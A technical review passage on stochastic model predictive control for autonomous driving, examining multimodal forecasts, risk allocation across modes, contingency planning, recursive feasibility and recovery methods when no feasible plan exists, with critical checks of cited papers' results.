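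Exchangeability is the hardest of these conditions to meet. The calibration runs contain actions recorded from an expert or another controller, whereas the shielded planner searches for its own. For the simulated car, it tries 192 sequences in each of seven rounds (1,344 in total) and gives more weight to those with a lower predicted cost. A sequence's predicted cost can be low because the sequence is good or because the network's forecast is too favourable. The search therefore tends to select forecasts with larger errors than the recorded ones. Kim and colleagues state that their coverage doesn't hold for all candidates at once, and that applying it to the selected plan requires the extra assumption.

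With the linear planner, the planned input cancels out of the error, so no search over plans can find one with unusually large errors. For a learned predictor, an engineer could collect new calibration runs from the shielded planner. Those runs would more closely resemble the plans in use, but the new quantile would change which plans the shield accepts, so the runs would again come from a slightly different planner from the one in use.

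## How should a planner treat a forecast with several modes?

Calibration can correct the size of a forecast's errors, but the planner still has to choose a path when the forecast has several modes. Suppose that in three seconds an oncoming cyclist will be about 2 m to the left or right of the middle of the road. Both positions are equally likely, and each has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A car collides with the cyclist if their centres come within 1.2 m of each other sideways.

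### What a single bell curve gets wrong

If an engineer fits one Gaussian to this forecast, its mean is the middle of the road and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 2.02 \text{ m}.$$

The fitted Gaussian's 95% band is ±3.96 m, which blocks the whole road. For a car in the middle, the Gaussian gives a collision probability of 45%, while the true probability is 0.4%.

The fit can also be unsafe. If the cyclist goes left with 95% probability and right with 5%, the fitted mean is 1.8 m to the left and the standard deviation is 0.92 m. The 98% band runs from 3.94 m on the left to 0.34 m on the right. The right-hand position lies wholly outside this band, so the band misses the cyclist 5% of the time instead of the intended 2%.

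Planning only for the likeliest mode avoids the blocked road but ignores the other modes. If the cyclist goes left with 90% probability, a plan that allows a 2% risk in that mode may pass through the position the cyclist would occupy on the right, for a total risk of almost 12%. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) includes a benchmark with the same structure, in which a robot's path may pass above or below an obstacle, and compares planning from the full set of possibilities with planning from their mean.

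When a planner replaces a forecast with several modes by a single Gaussian, the effect depends on where the limit lies. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri, 2026) simulates machines whose motion is disturbed by noise with two peaks. In one test, a robot had to drive as close to a line as possible without crossing it. At each step, the noise pushed it about 0.1 towards the line with 80% probability and about 0.4 away from it with 20%. For a 1% risk after one step, the true distribution requires a margin of 0.17, while a fitted Gaussian requires 0.47. The Gaussian's margin is larger because a Gaussian is symmetric, so the large pushes away from the line also widen it towards the line.

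The Gaussian planner stopped well short of the line in every run, at an average cost of 92.0. The planner that used the two-peaked distribution got closer, at a cost of 86.8, but crossed the line in some runs. In a second test, with two obstacles to avoid, the Gaussian planner had a higher cost (48.1 against 44.9) and also violated the constraints, while the two-peaked planner did not. With only 20 runs per test, these results indicate what can happen, but not reliably how often. Prattis and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers each plan when the planner makes it, but not the machine's actual path when it replans along the way. The theorem about resets also doesn't cover two-peaked noise. Computing a plan took longer than the time between steps in both tests (249 milliseconds against 100 in the first, and 483 against 300 in the second).

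### Dividing the risk among modes

A Gaussian mixture keeps the possibilities apart. It lists $J$ modes, each with a probability $\pi_j$, a mean $\mu_j$ and a covariance $\Sigma_j$, and the density of the other vehicle's position $o$ is

$$p(o) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(o;\mu_j,\Sigma_j).$$

Many learned forecasters predict several modes. MultiPath, for example, is a neural network that starts from a fixed set of typical trajectories, assigns each a probability, and adjusts each to fit the scene.

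If $\varepsilon_j$ is the collision probability in mode $j$, a chance constraint with a total risk of $\varepsilon$ becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\,\varepsilon_j \le \varepsilon.$$

The simplest way to meet the total risk limit is to allow the same risk $\varepsilon$ in every mode. The mode probabilities then drop out, because they add up to one. However, equal risks can require wider margins than necessary. Suppose again that the cyclist goes left with 90% probability and the total limit is 2%. With equal risks, a car that passes between the two positions needs an extra 0.62 m on each side, or 1.23 m in all. If the planner allows a 10% risk in the unlikely mode and 1.1% in the likely one, the margins are 0.38 m and 0.69 m, or 1.07 m in all. With the two positions 4 m apart, the car has 1.6 m to spare, so either choice works. If they were 3.5 m apart, it would have 1.1 m, and only the unequal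 risks would let it pass between them.

Nair, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving with Uncertain, Multi-modal Predictions*, let the planner choose how to divide the risk among the modes while it plans. The margin in mode $j$ is $\eta_j$ standard deviations. Choosing $\eta_j$ together with the car's reactions makes the problem non-convex, because the two are multiplied together. To avoid this, they require the constraint to hold at both ends of the range of $\eta_j$, zero and a chosen maximum. For any fixed reactions the constraint is convex in $\eta_j$, so it also holds everywhere in between. The resulting plan is slightly cautious, but a fast convex solver can handle the problem.

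The published settings for the experiments are not quite consistent. The range given for $\eta_j$ ends at two standard deviations, which corresponds to at most a 97.7% chance of avoiding a collision in each mode. No weighted average of these chances can reach the 98% or 99% that the tests were meant to enforce. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how often the planner finds a solution than of the probability it guarantees.

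### A rare mode can be fatal and still pass

Limiting the collision risk summed over modes lets the planner ignore any mode whose probability is below the limit, which few engineers would want. If a mode has a probability of 1% and the car is certain to collide in it, the mode adds 0.01 × 1 = 1% to the total. The plan still meets a 2% limit if the risk in the other modes is at most 1.01%. An optimiser will ignore such a mode if that saves time and the total stays within the limit. Over 1,000 such encounters, about ten would end in a collision that the forecaster had listed as a possibility.

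Lowering the total limit below 1% would exclude this case, but a mode with a probability of 0.5% could then cause the same problem. Assigning equal risk to every mode prevents the problem at any mode probability, but requires the wider margins described above. Capping the risk in each mode is a compromise. Nair and colleagues need each $\varepsilon_j$ to be at most one half to keep their problem convex, so their planner cannot accept a plan that is certain to collide in one of the modes, but it can accept a 50% risk there. In a mode with a probability of 1%, that risk uses only half a percentage point of the total limit, and an engineer would probably want a much lower cap for a safety layer.

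Limiting the average severity of violations can still allow a collision in a rare mode. Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty*, develop a version of mixture planning that limits conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes. If that average covers the worst 2% of outcomes, a mode with 1% probability can make up half of it. The car could then overlap an obstacle by 1 m in the rare mode and still satisfy the constraint, provided it has at least 1 m of clearance in the other half. The constraint forces the car to leave more room in those other outcomes, but it doesn't forbid the collision unless the engineer counts all clearances as zero.

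These remedies apply only to modes that reach the planner. An earlier version of *Stochastic MPC with Multi-modal Predictions for Traffic Intersections* (Nair, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2021) used a forecaster with 16 typical trajectories, kept the three most probable and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. This shortens the computation, but if the 13 discarded modes have a combined probability of 5%, they can use up the entire 5% risk allowed in those tests without appearing in any constraint. A designer who discards modes should first subtract their combined probability from the allowed risk.

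### Plans that branch

The car will usually learn more before it has to commit, so it can often wait to choose between plans instead of following one that must be acceptable in every mode. Suppose it is travelling at 10 m/s, 25 m before the point where an oncoming car might turn across its path. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop. If it follows a single fixed sequence of inputs, it has to slow down or stop every time, because that sequence must avoid a collision whether or not the other car turns. If the other car's intention will be clear within one second, the car can instead keep its speed for 10 m and then, with 15 m left, either continue or brake. If the intention takes longer than 1.25 seconds to become clear, the car has to start slowing down before it knows.

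A branching plan handles several modes by using the same inputs in every branch until the mode becomes known, after which the branches may differ. The planner has to guess how long the shared part lasts. If the guess is too short, the plan will rely on information the car won't have yet.

In 2021, Nair and colleagues let the plan branch at the first step from which the confidence ellipses of all the modes stay separate. If two possible paths move 0.4 m further apart at each step and each has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, their 95% intervals (±0.59 m) separate at the third step, when the paths are 1.2 m apart. From then on, the method treats the mode as known exactly, which is an approximation because a driver can still change course.

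The 2023 version allows several branch points and delays each branch by one step, to give the car time to observe what has happened. It also lets the car react within a mode. In mode $j$, the input at step $k$ is

$$u_k^{j} = h_k^{j} + K_k^{j}\,(o_k-\mu_k^{j}) + \sum_{l<k} M_{l,k}^{j}\,w_l.$$

The first term is the planned input, the second responds when the other vehicle deviates from its forecast position, and the third responds to disturbances of the controlled car. If the other vehicle brakes harder than predicted and the car brakes as well, the distance between them varies less than either position, so the plan needs a smaller margin.

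In a simulation, a car approached a yellow light with another vehicle less than 13 m behind it. Driving on could be illegal if the light turned red, and stopping could cause a rear-end collision if the follower did not brake. A planner that used a single input sequence never found a feasible plan, and the car collided with the follower. The branching planner crossed the light when the follower kept its speed and stopped when the follower braked and the light turned red.

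Nair and colleagues also ran 50 simulations of a left turn across oncoming traffic and 50 of a lane change between two vehicles. The table shows the share of planning problems that had a solution.

| Planner | Left turn | Lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Single input sequence, equal risks | 81.14% | 82.55% |
| Branches and reactions, equal risks | 98.37% | 96.08% |
| Branches and reactions, chosen risks | 99.88% | 98.76% |

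Most of the improvement came from letting the plan depend on what the car observes. Choosing the risks cut the remaining failures in the left turn from about one problem in 61 to one in 800. Traffic lengthened the left turn by 9%, compared with 53% for the single sequence. In the lane change, each plan took 397 milliseconds to compute on average, longer than the simulated step of 200 milliseconds. The simulator paused during computation, so the results don't include the delay.

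They then tested the lane change with a full-scale car on a test site, surrounded by virtual vehicles. Updating different parts of the plan at different rates let the car issue commands ten times a second. The single-sequence planner could no longer find a feasible plan and had to hand over to a controller that kept the lane and braked, while the branching planner completed the manoeuvre. The car kept a larger sideways distance when the forecast gave the vehicle ahead a 90% probability of changing lanes instead of 10%.

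In the left-turn simulations, the oncoming vehicle always drove straight on, which is the mode that conflicts with the turn. But its own controller also acted to avoid collisions, so the planner was not solely responsible for keeping the two apart. In the lane-change tests, the other vehicles always stayed in their lanes, both in simulation and around the real car. Those tests therefore show how much performance the car loses through caution when no other vehicle changes lanes, but not how often it would have avoided a collision if one had.

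### Sharing only the first step

Contingency planning takes the same idea further by making the shared part as short as possible. *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) computes several trajectories at once, each covering some of the modes, and requires only the first input to be the same. The car applies that input and plans again. All the trajectories share the position it reaches next, so the planner has checked that position against every mode. The car therefore meets its chance constraint as long as the planner can always find a plan.

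The difficulty lies in that condition. Suppose one trajectory brakes from the second step and another accelerates to pass in front. If the mode is still unclear one step later, a single input has to begin both manoeuvres, and there may be no such input. Shifting the previous plan forward by one step, as is usual, doesn't help because its trajectories have already diverged. For this reason, Ren and colleagues don't prove that the contingency planner remains feasible.

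Recent planners lengthen the part of the plan shared across modes or place stricter requirements on it. *CoPlanner* (2025) generates one short segment followed by several long continuations. *CogDrive* (2025) computes a short emergency trajectory that must be safe in every predicted mode, and a longer one that follows the mode most consistent with the latest observations.

A safety layer could use a stronger version of that emergency trajectory as its backup plan. If a single complete plan, such as stopping before the junction, is safe in every mode, the planner can use it for all the branches, so they always have a shared first input. The layer would pass the policy's action whenever the vehicle could still make such a stop afterwards. At the traffic light, no such plan existed, because stopping was dangerous in one mode and driving on was forbidden in another.

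*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 planner whose trajectories must each end in one of two separate terminal safe sets, either behind the other vehicles or ahead of them, but need not all end in the same one. This constraint allows a proof of recursive feasibility. Because the proof covers the worst case, it requires bounds on what the other vehicles may do.

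### How must successive forecasts be related?

The standard proof of recursive feasibility reuses the old plan. A new forecast can invalidate this argument by moving the allowed region, even if the controlled car has followed its plan perfectly. Ren and colleagues ask what successive forecasts must have in common for the old plan to remain feasible.

They consider a manoeuvre that ends at a fixed time, such as a turn or a lane change, so the old plan needs no extra step at the end. They also assume that the controlled car follows its model exactly, so the only uncertainty is about the other vehicles, whose edges form the boundaries of the forbidden regions. Any error in the car's own motion would need an additional margin.

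Their proof rests on two conditions. The number of modes must not increase from one forecast to the next. And for each mode and each future time $t$, any shift in the predicted mean must be small compared with the reduction in uncertainty:

$$\|\mu^{t|\tau}-\mu^{t|\tau+1}\| \;\le\; \Gamma\left(\sqrt{\|\Sigma^{t|\tau}\|}-\sqrt{\|\Sigma^{t|\tau+1}\|}\right).$$

Here $\mu^{t|\tau}$ is the mean predicted at step $\tau$ for time $t$, $\|\Sigma\|$ measures the overall size of the covariance matrix, and $\Gamma$ is the number of standard deviations that the permitted risk requires. In one dimension, the new interval $\mu \pm \Gamma\sigma$ must lie inside the old one, so a plan that avoided the old interval also avoids the new one. With a 2% risk, $\Gamma$ is 2.05, so if the standard deviation falls from 0.30 m to 0.25 m, the mean may move by at most 10 cm.

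The argument requires the risk to be the same in every mode. If the planner could choose how to divide the risk among the modes, a change in the mode probabilities would change $\Gamma$ for some modes, and the new interval might be wider even though the forecast had become more precise.

In several dimensions, the overall uncertainty may shrink while the uncertainty in one direction grows. The robust planner in Ren and colleagues guards against this by tightening the constraints. Write $\tilde x$ for the car's state with a 1 added at the end, which lets one product describe both the direction and the position of an obstacle's edge. The ordinary margin $\Gamma\sqrt{\tilde x^\top\Sigma\tilde x}$ becomes

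$$\Gamma\,\sqrt{\|\Sigma\|}\;\|\tilde x\|,$$

which is never smaller. It can be very much larger. Suppose only the position of the edge is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. At a 2% risk, the ordinary margin is 0.41 m. The tightened margin multiplies this by the length of $\tilde x$, which is about 10 if the car is 10 m from the origin of the coordinate system. The margin is then 4.1 m, for a reason that has nothing to do with traffic.

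### Can a learned forecaster meet the condition?

Even a perfect forecaster would often break the second condition. If its predictions are as accurate as they claim to be, the variance that disappears between two forecasts has to reappear as movement of the mean. When the standard deviation falls from 0.30 m to 0.25 m, the mean moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.30^2-0.25^2}\approx 0.17 \text{ m}.$$

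The condition allows a shift of only 10 cm, so for Gaussian forecasts it fails about 54% of the time. More frequent replanning increases the failure rate. If the standard deviation falls only from 0.30 m to 0.29 m between plans, the allowed shift is 2 cm while the typical shift is almost 8 cm, and the condition fails 79% of the time. About half of these shifts are harmless because they move the other vehicle away from the car, and the old plan may have clearance to absorb others. But a guarantee based on this condition requires forecasts to change less than well-calibrated forecasts do.

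Ren and colleagues confirmed the proof in lane-change simulations, using forecasts built to meet its assumptions by halving the covariance at each update. The robust planner always found a plan, as the proof guarantees. Their nominal planner, which uses the ordinary margins and has no such proof, also always found a plan and reached a lower cost. The simulations, with ten runs per scenario, show that the robust planner works as intended but not that its extra caution was necessary.

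They then used Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts the paths of road users, in the driving simulator CARLA. The forecasts violated the condition because, when another vehicle turned, the predicted mean moved substantially from one step to the next and the covariance sometimes grew. They ran 100 trials at a T-junction with one other vehicle and 100 at a star-shaped junction with two. Every trial began with a feasible plan, and the table shows how many reached the goal without losing feasibility.

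| Planner | T-junction | Star-shaped junction | Average longest computation per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 93 | 92 | 3.05 s and 4.65 s |
| Robust | 85 | 0 | 2.89 s at the T-junction |
| Contingency | 97 | 95 | 14.1 s and 6.84 s |

The planner with the proof did worst, because without the condition on forecasts that the proof requires, its wide margins gave no guarantee and left it with fewer possible paths. At the T-junction, it stopped until the other vehicle had left and took 8.3 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 6.9 for the nominal planner. The difference between the contingency and nominal planners is too small to establish from 100 trials. All three planners took several seconds to compute some plans, although they were supposed to replan every half second.

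Ren and colleagues report a collision rate of 0%, against a permitted 5%. They calculated it by drawing 10,000 new positions from the same forecast that the planner had used, and only for trials that stayed feasible. This confirms that the constraints are cautious if the forecast is right. It doesn't measure how often real vehicles would deviate from the forecast, and it excludes the seven or eight trials in which the nominal planner failed to find a feasible plan.

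Better forecasting would help, but it can't remove the conflict if the forecaster learns something at every step. A designer could instead give the planner a forecast that changes more slowly than the network's output. For example, the planner could keep the old interval for each mode until the new one fits inside it. This preserves feasibility, but if the other vehicle has moved outside the old interval, that interval no longer has the stated probability of containing it. The designer could also widen the initial intervals so that later ones will probably stay inside them, and count the cases where they don't toward the total risk.

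### When the modes themselves change

The condition on means and covariances doesn't cover mode probabilities, which can change abruptly when a vehicle starts to indicate or brake. Such a change can affect feasibility if the planner chooses the risk for each mode, but not if every mode has the same risk, because then the probabilities don't appear in the constraints. Suppose the cyclist has a 1% probability of going right, and the planner has accepted a 50% collision risk in that mode, which means no extra margin beyond the 1.2 m. At the next step, the probability rises to 30%. A plan that limits the risk to 2% in each mode now needs another 0.62 m. If steering can shift the car by at most 0.2 m per step, as in the running example, adding that margin takes four steps, and the cyclist may arrive sooner.

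Large jumps in a mode's probability should be rare if the mode probabilities are accurate. A mode that starts at 1% can reach 30% or more in at most one encounter in 30, because otherwise it would occur more than 1% of the time. But this bound is an average over encounters, and when the probability does jump, the planner has left the car no room to respond. A cap on the risk per mode limits how far the car would then have to move.

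A planner that follows the most likely mode can change course when the forecast changes only slightly. If two modes have probabilities of 51% and 49%, a shift of two percentage points reverses their order, and the car starts to move to the other side. Repeated reversals can use up the distance in which either manoeuvre would have worked.

*Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (Manas and Paschke, 2026) requires one trajectory to keep a minimum distance from every predicted path, whatever its probability. The number of constraints grows with the total number of modes, not the number of combinations of modes, so the method doesn't need a separate branch for each combination. A mode with 1% probability restricts the car as much as one with 90%. This keeps the planner from ignoring a rare but fatal mode, but it may leave no plan where a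 branching planner would find one. Each mode is also a single path with no spread, so the fixed distance has to cover any error within a mode.

Manas and Paschke's planner uses the modes' probabilities only to decide when to wait. If another vehicle is within 9 m and the two most likely modes of its forecast differ by less than 0.25 in probability, the planner can postpone its decision for a tenth of a second, but only if a separate check finds a control that keeps the required distance. In simulations of six motorway and junction scenarios, they observed no collisions or rule violations, and their planner succeeded more often than those they compared it with.

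Postponing a decision still uses up room. The car in the braking example has 12.5 m to spare before it must brake, and at 10 m/s, twelve postponements without slowing down would use 12 m of that. If the probabilities stay near 55% and 45%, the planner has the same reason to wait at every step. The check prevents the car from coming too close in the meantime, but it doesn't ensure progress. A car that waits for certainty may hesitate at the junction until the other vehicle has gone.

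A mode can also appear late, for instance when a cyclist emerges from behind a parked van. This breaks the condition that the number of modes must not increase, and no margin around the existing modes prepares the car for it. According to the review of contingency planning, most schemes don't explicitly assess what might be hidden, although a 2024 method does plan for possible unseen vehicles. Discarding improbable modes creates the same problem artificially. For example, if the planner keeps only the three most probable modes, a mode that rises from fourth to third between forecasts is treated as new. Keeping every recently forecast mode would prevent this but add constraints.

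Merging two modes can make planning harder, even though it leaves fewer modes to consider. Suppose the car is already passing between the cyclist's two possible positions when the forecaster replaces them with a single Gaussian. The new mean is 2 m from each of the old ones, and the standard deviation rises from 0.3 m to 2.02 m. The cyclist is no more likely to be in the middle than before, but the new 95% band covers the whole road, including the gap the car has entered. The planner then has no feasible plan, and braking may keep the car in the gap for longer. To prevent this, the planner can keep the two old modes until a later observation rules one out.

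## What happens when a large error leaves no feasible plan?

A large disturbance to the car can leave a planner without a feasible plan, just as a change of forecast can. With unbounded noise, this eventually happens to every planner that starts from the measured state, because a feasible plan exists only for a limited range of states and each new disturbance may carry the car out of that range. If the chance of this is at least $q > 0$ at every step, the probability of $k$ steps without it is at most $(1-q)^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows.

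In the running example, the planned line must stay within 0.70 m of the road's centre. Suppose the pushes follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 0.05 m. Even if the planner could return the car to the exact centre at every step, a push of more than 0.70 m would occur about once in 6,500 steps, or every 11 minutes at ten steps a second. The chance of driving for an hour without one is about 0.4%.

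### A slow drift or a single jump

A Gaussian push of 0.70 m would be 14 standard deviations and practically never occurs, so with Gaussian pushes the error has to build up over several steps. If the car follows a fixed line, its error then exceeds 0.70 m in about one step in a billion. When the error reaches 0.70 m, it has on average been 0.24 m ten steps earlier, 0.41 m five steps earlier and 0.63 m one step earlier. With the t distribution, the error is usually ordinary in size one step earlier, and a single push causes nearly all of the 0.70 m.

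Unlike a jump, a drift gives the layer time to steer back while plans still exist. A jump also tends to push the car further. A Gaussian error that has just passed 0.70 m is almost never beyond 1 m, so the car is nearly always still on the road when the planner fails. With the t distribution, about a third of the pushes larger than 0.70 m are also larger than 1 m, so the car is often already off the road when the planner fails.

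### Solvable, but off the road

With indirect feedback, the planning problem stays solvable wherever the car is. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2024), in *Measured-state conditioned recursive feasibility for stochastic model predictive control*, object that the same state can then count as infeasible at the start of a run and feasible later. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, compare this to a driver who set out with a low chance of a puncture but still has to fix the tyre once it is flat.

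The original guarantee was always an average over runs, so the objection doesn't make it false, but the guarantee doesn't specify how to recover this particular car. With indirect feedback, the steering correction still acts on the measured error, though it may be slow.

Suppose the line is 0.60 m right of centre, a gust has pushed the car to 1.30 m, and no more gusts follow. The steering can shift the car by at most 0.2 m per step, and the policy keeps commanding a move of 5 cm to the right. The table shows how this simplified car would respond under each of the procedures explained below.

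| Response | When it takes effect | First move | Steps until the car is back on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer with indirect feedback | At every step | 3 cm right | 9 |
| Follow the old plan and ignore the policy | When no plan starts at the measured position | 7 cm left | 6 |
| Relax the limits by the least total amount | When the limits can't all be met | 20 cm left | 2 |
| Stretch the limits to fit the measured position, with a hard steering limit | When the limits can't all be met | 20 cm left | 2 |
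| Backup controller that removes a tenth of the distance from the centre | When the layer can't verify the policy's action | 13 cm left | 3 |

### Following the old plan

Hewing and Zeilinger's 2018 rule falls back on the old plan when no feasible plan starts at the measured state. The planner can solve the problem again from the predicted state or apply the stored inputs plus the steering correction. Hewing and Zeilinger expect solving again to perform better, but their proof that the chance constraints hold covers both options.

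The probability calculated from the start of the run still holds under the theorem's conditions on the noise, but the car loses any assurance that depends on where it is now. The steering correction is also a fixed multiple of the error, regardless of the limits, so a large error can produce a command that the car can't carry out or push another variable past its limit.

Hewing and Zeilinger tested unmodelled shocks on a simulated mass whose velocity had to stay between −1.2 and 1.2 with at least 60% probability. At every tenth step, the variance of the disturbance to the mass's position rose from 0.01 to 10 (a rise in standard deviation from 0.1 to about 3.2). In the steps just after a shock, the 2018 rule kept the velocity within these limits in 72.0% of cases, compared with 32.0% for the earlier rule that also required a lower cost.

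The shocks moved the position, but the limit was on the velocity. A planner that restarts can schedule a slow return that respects the limit. A planner that keeps its old planned path relies on the steering correction for the return, which probably explains most of the violations. The two planners also tightened their limits differently, so the restart rule may not explain the whole gap between them.

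We can't learn much from this test about what to do when no feasible plan exists, because one usually existed. With a horizon of 30 steps and a planned velocity of up to 0.25, a plan could bring the mass back from a distance of about 7, and most of the shocks were smaller than that. The 32.0% comes mainly from refusing plans that were available. The theorem doesn't guarantee the 72.0%, because it assumes that the noise has the same distribution at every step.

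### Relaxing the limits by the least amount

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a recovery mechanism to the predictive safety filter. At every step, the layer first calculates how far the limits must give way. Let $c(x) \le 0$ describe the allowed states, so that $c(x) = |x| - 1$ for the car on its road. The layer solves

$$\min_{u,\,\xi}\; \alpha_f\,\xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\|\xi_i\|$$

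subject to

$$x_0 = x(k), \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad u_i \in U, \quad c(x_i) \le \xi_i - \Delta_i, \quad h_f(x_N) \le \xi_N, \quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which the plan may exceed the limit at step $i$. The function $h_f$ is a control barrier function, written here so that it is zero or negative inside the terminal safe set. Near that set, some input can always reduce it. With the slacks fixed, the layer solves a second problem to find the input closest to the policy's proposal. If every slack is zero, the result is an ordinary safety filter. After the gust in the example, only full steering to the left achieves the smallest total slack, so the policy's proposal has no effect until the car is back on the road.

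The numbers $\Delta_i$ make the limits slightly stricter for later steps of the plan. Without them, allowing and penalising violations would not guarantee recovery, because each new plan could postpone the same violation. In the simulated car of Wabersich and Zeilinger, $\Delta_i$ is $0.004i$. If the plan is 0.05 over the original limit at step three, the slack there is 0.062. One step later, the same point is at step two of the plan, where the slack is 0.058. The total slack therefore falls even if the planner keeps following its old plan. The weight $\alpha_f$ has to be large enough that progress towards the terminal set outweighs any new violation near the end of the horizon.

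The optimisation has a solution from any state, and the inputs always respect their physical limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the total slack then falls towards zero if the model is exact, no further disturbance arrives, and the system starts inside a bounded recovery region. The proof does not bound the recovery time, and it gives no probabilities because the model contains no noise. With a heavy-tailed disturbance, a jump may take the system outside the recovery region, or a second jump may arrive during the return. The limits on the car's state are suspended while it recovers. Because the optimisation sums violations over time, it penalises a 1 m violation for one step about as much as a 10 cm violation for ten.

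In Wabersich and Zeilinger's car simulation, the car had to stay within 2 m of a centre line at about 5 m/s. They started it at the extreme points of the recovery region, and it returned to safety every time. These runs test recovery from a bad starting point, not from repeated gusts. For a nonlinear car model, the recovery region comes from an optimisation that may have several local solutions. The suggested remedy is to try many random starting guesses, which makes a mistake unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

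### Stretching the limits to fit the measured state

Fiacchini and colleagues keep the noise in the model and always plan from the measured state. Their 2025 planner may multiply the state limits by a factor $\gamma_x$ and the input limits by a factor $\gamma_u$, at a price:

$$\min\; J + \eta\,\max(\gamma_x - 1,\ \gamma_u - 1)$$

subject to

$$z_0 = x(k), \quad z_i \in \gamma_x X \ominus R_i, \quad v_i \in \gamma_u U \ominus K R_i, \quad \gamma_x,\gamma_u \ge 1.$$

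Here $J$ is the usual planning cost, $R_i$ is the error band after $i$ steps, and $\eta$ is a large penalty. Both factors are at or very close to one whenever a plan exists within the original limits. The problem stays convex, so it is quick to solve.

The constraints apply from the first predicted step onwards, and an engineer has to decide separately how to limit the input applied now. For the car at 1.30 m, with exact 98% margins for Gaussian noise, a planner with no limit on the first input can keep the road at its true width only by commanding a move of at least 42 cm, more than twice what the steering can do. With a hard limit of 20 cm, it has to treat the road as extending to 1.22 m. If that limit can be relaxed along with the others, the planner treats the road as extending to 1.18 m and commands a move of 24 cm, which the steering still cannot do.

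A real actuator needs the hard limit, but Fiacchini and colleagues acknowledge that it invalidates their feasibility result. In one of their simulations, a mass started in a state from which an ordinary planner found no plan. With the hard limit, the initial forecast gave a 99% chance that the state would be inside the planner's safe region at step three, and practically 100% at step four. In 1,000 runs, it was never inside at either step. The forecast was based on later inputs that exceeded the limit and so couldn't be applied. State forecasts were far more accurate in the other two versions.

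When the method works as intended, it guarantees that the car will be within the stretched limits with the stated probability, calculated from where it is now. This is more relevant to the driver than a probability calculated from the start of the trip. But if the car has a 98% chance of being within 1.22 m of the centre and the road ends at 1 m, its chance of being on the road may be lower than 98%.

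Fiacchini and colleagues also state that the factors do not increase on average from one step to the next, and that their average tends to one. This can't be literally true under unbounded noise. If a feasible plan exists now, both factors can be one. They can never be smaller, and a large enough gust makes them bigger, so their average at the next step must be above one. The factors more plausibly shrink on average after a large shock, while the car is returning to the safe region. In the simulations, the state was back inside that region by step five in at least 97% of runs, even with the hard limit.

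Their margins need only the variance of the noise, so they cover heavy tails as long as the variance is finite. However, the simplified formula for the band adds standard deviations instead of variances, as if the pushes were perfectly correlated. In the running example, this widens the 98% Gaussian band from ±0.27 m to ±1.16 m, which is too wide for the road. An engineer would need firmer steering feedback or a better formula.

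In simulations with Gaussian noise, the planner achieved a 23% lower objective value (lower is better) than one that returned to its old plan, when both started near the edge of what the old-plan method could handle. When both started well inside the limits, the values were practically equal. The simulations near the edge did not limit the first input, so the improvement may not carry over to a machine with a mechanical stop.

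### Handing over to a backup controller

The layer can also work without a planner. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) assumes that an engineer has designed a simple backup controller and verified a set of states within which that controller can keep the machine indefinitely. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, learns the machine's dynamics from data.

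Before each action, the layer forecasts what would happen if the policy acted once and the backup controller then took over. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that represents the uncertainty. If all the ellipsoids lie inside the safety limits and the last one lies inside the verified set, the layer applies the policy's action. Otherwise it applies the backup controller's action. The layer always has an action to apply because it doesn't have to search for a feasible plan.

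The guarantee covers a whole run and uses the union bound to limit the total risk. The proof assumes that disturbances have a known bound, that the learned model's uncertainty is well calibrated, and that skew and heavy tails in the predicted states are negligible. These assumptions exclude the jumps that can leave no feasible plan. After such a jump, the backup controller still runs, but the guarantee no longer applies.

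The ellipsoids are also smaller than their stated probability requires. Goodall sets their size from a one-dimensional Gaussian, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for a risk of one in 10,000. With four state variables, a Gaussian sample falls outside an ellipsoid of that size about 0.8% of the time. The size is adequate when only a single limit on one variable matters, but with several limits the risk would have to be divided among them.

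Goodall tested the layer on ten simulated tasks with five independent runs each. The table compares the layer's results on four of these tasks with those of Constrained Policy Optimization, a learning method that limits the expected number of violations but has no runtime layer. The return is the total reward, so higher is better.

| Task | Guaranteed safety | Observed safety with the layer | Return with the layer | Observed safety and return without it |
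|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart at a target speed | 98% | 100% | 30.7 | 98.0%, 152.0 |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 90% | 100% | 91.3 | 99.5%, −30.4 |
| Steering past an obstacle (harder version) | 98% | 100% | 22.9 | 93.9%, 15.3 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 90% | 100% | 1,000 | 97.6%, 1,005 |

Across all ten tasks, the guaranteed safety levels ranged from 90% to 99%, and observed safety was 100% at the end of training. Violations occurred early in training, before the model was well calibrated. The caption of the published results gives a per-step risk of one in 100,000, but the bounds fit one in 10,000. For example, the Hopper's episodes last 1,000 steps, so a per-step risk of one in 10,000 gives about a 10% risk per episode, which matches its 90% guarantee.

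In the Hopper task, the layer intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted and the backup controller alone produced the perfect safety record. The robot earned the full reward of 1,000 for staying upright and nothing for moving forward. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the limits of a linear backup controller and to the small set of states that could be verified for such a complex machine. A layer that hands over control whenever it lacks a proof of safety can be completely safe and still prevent the machine from doing its job.

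### What a stronger reaction costs

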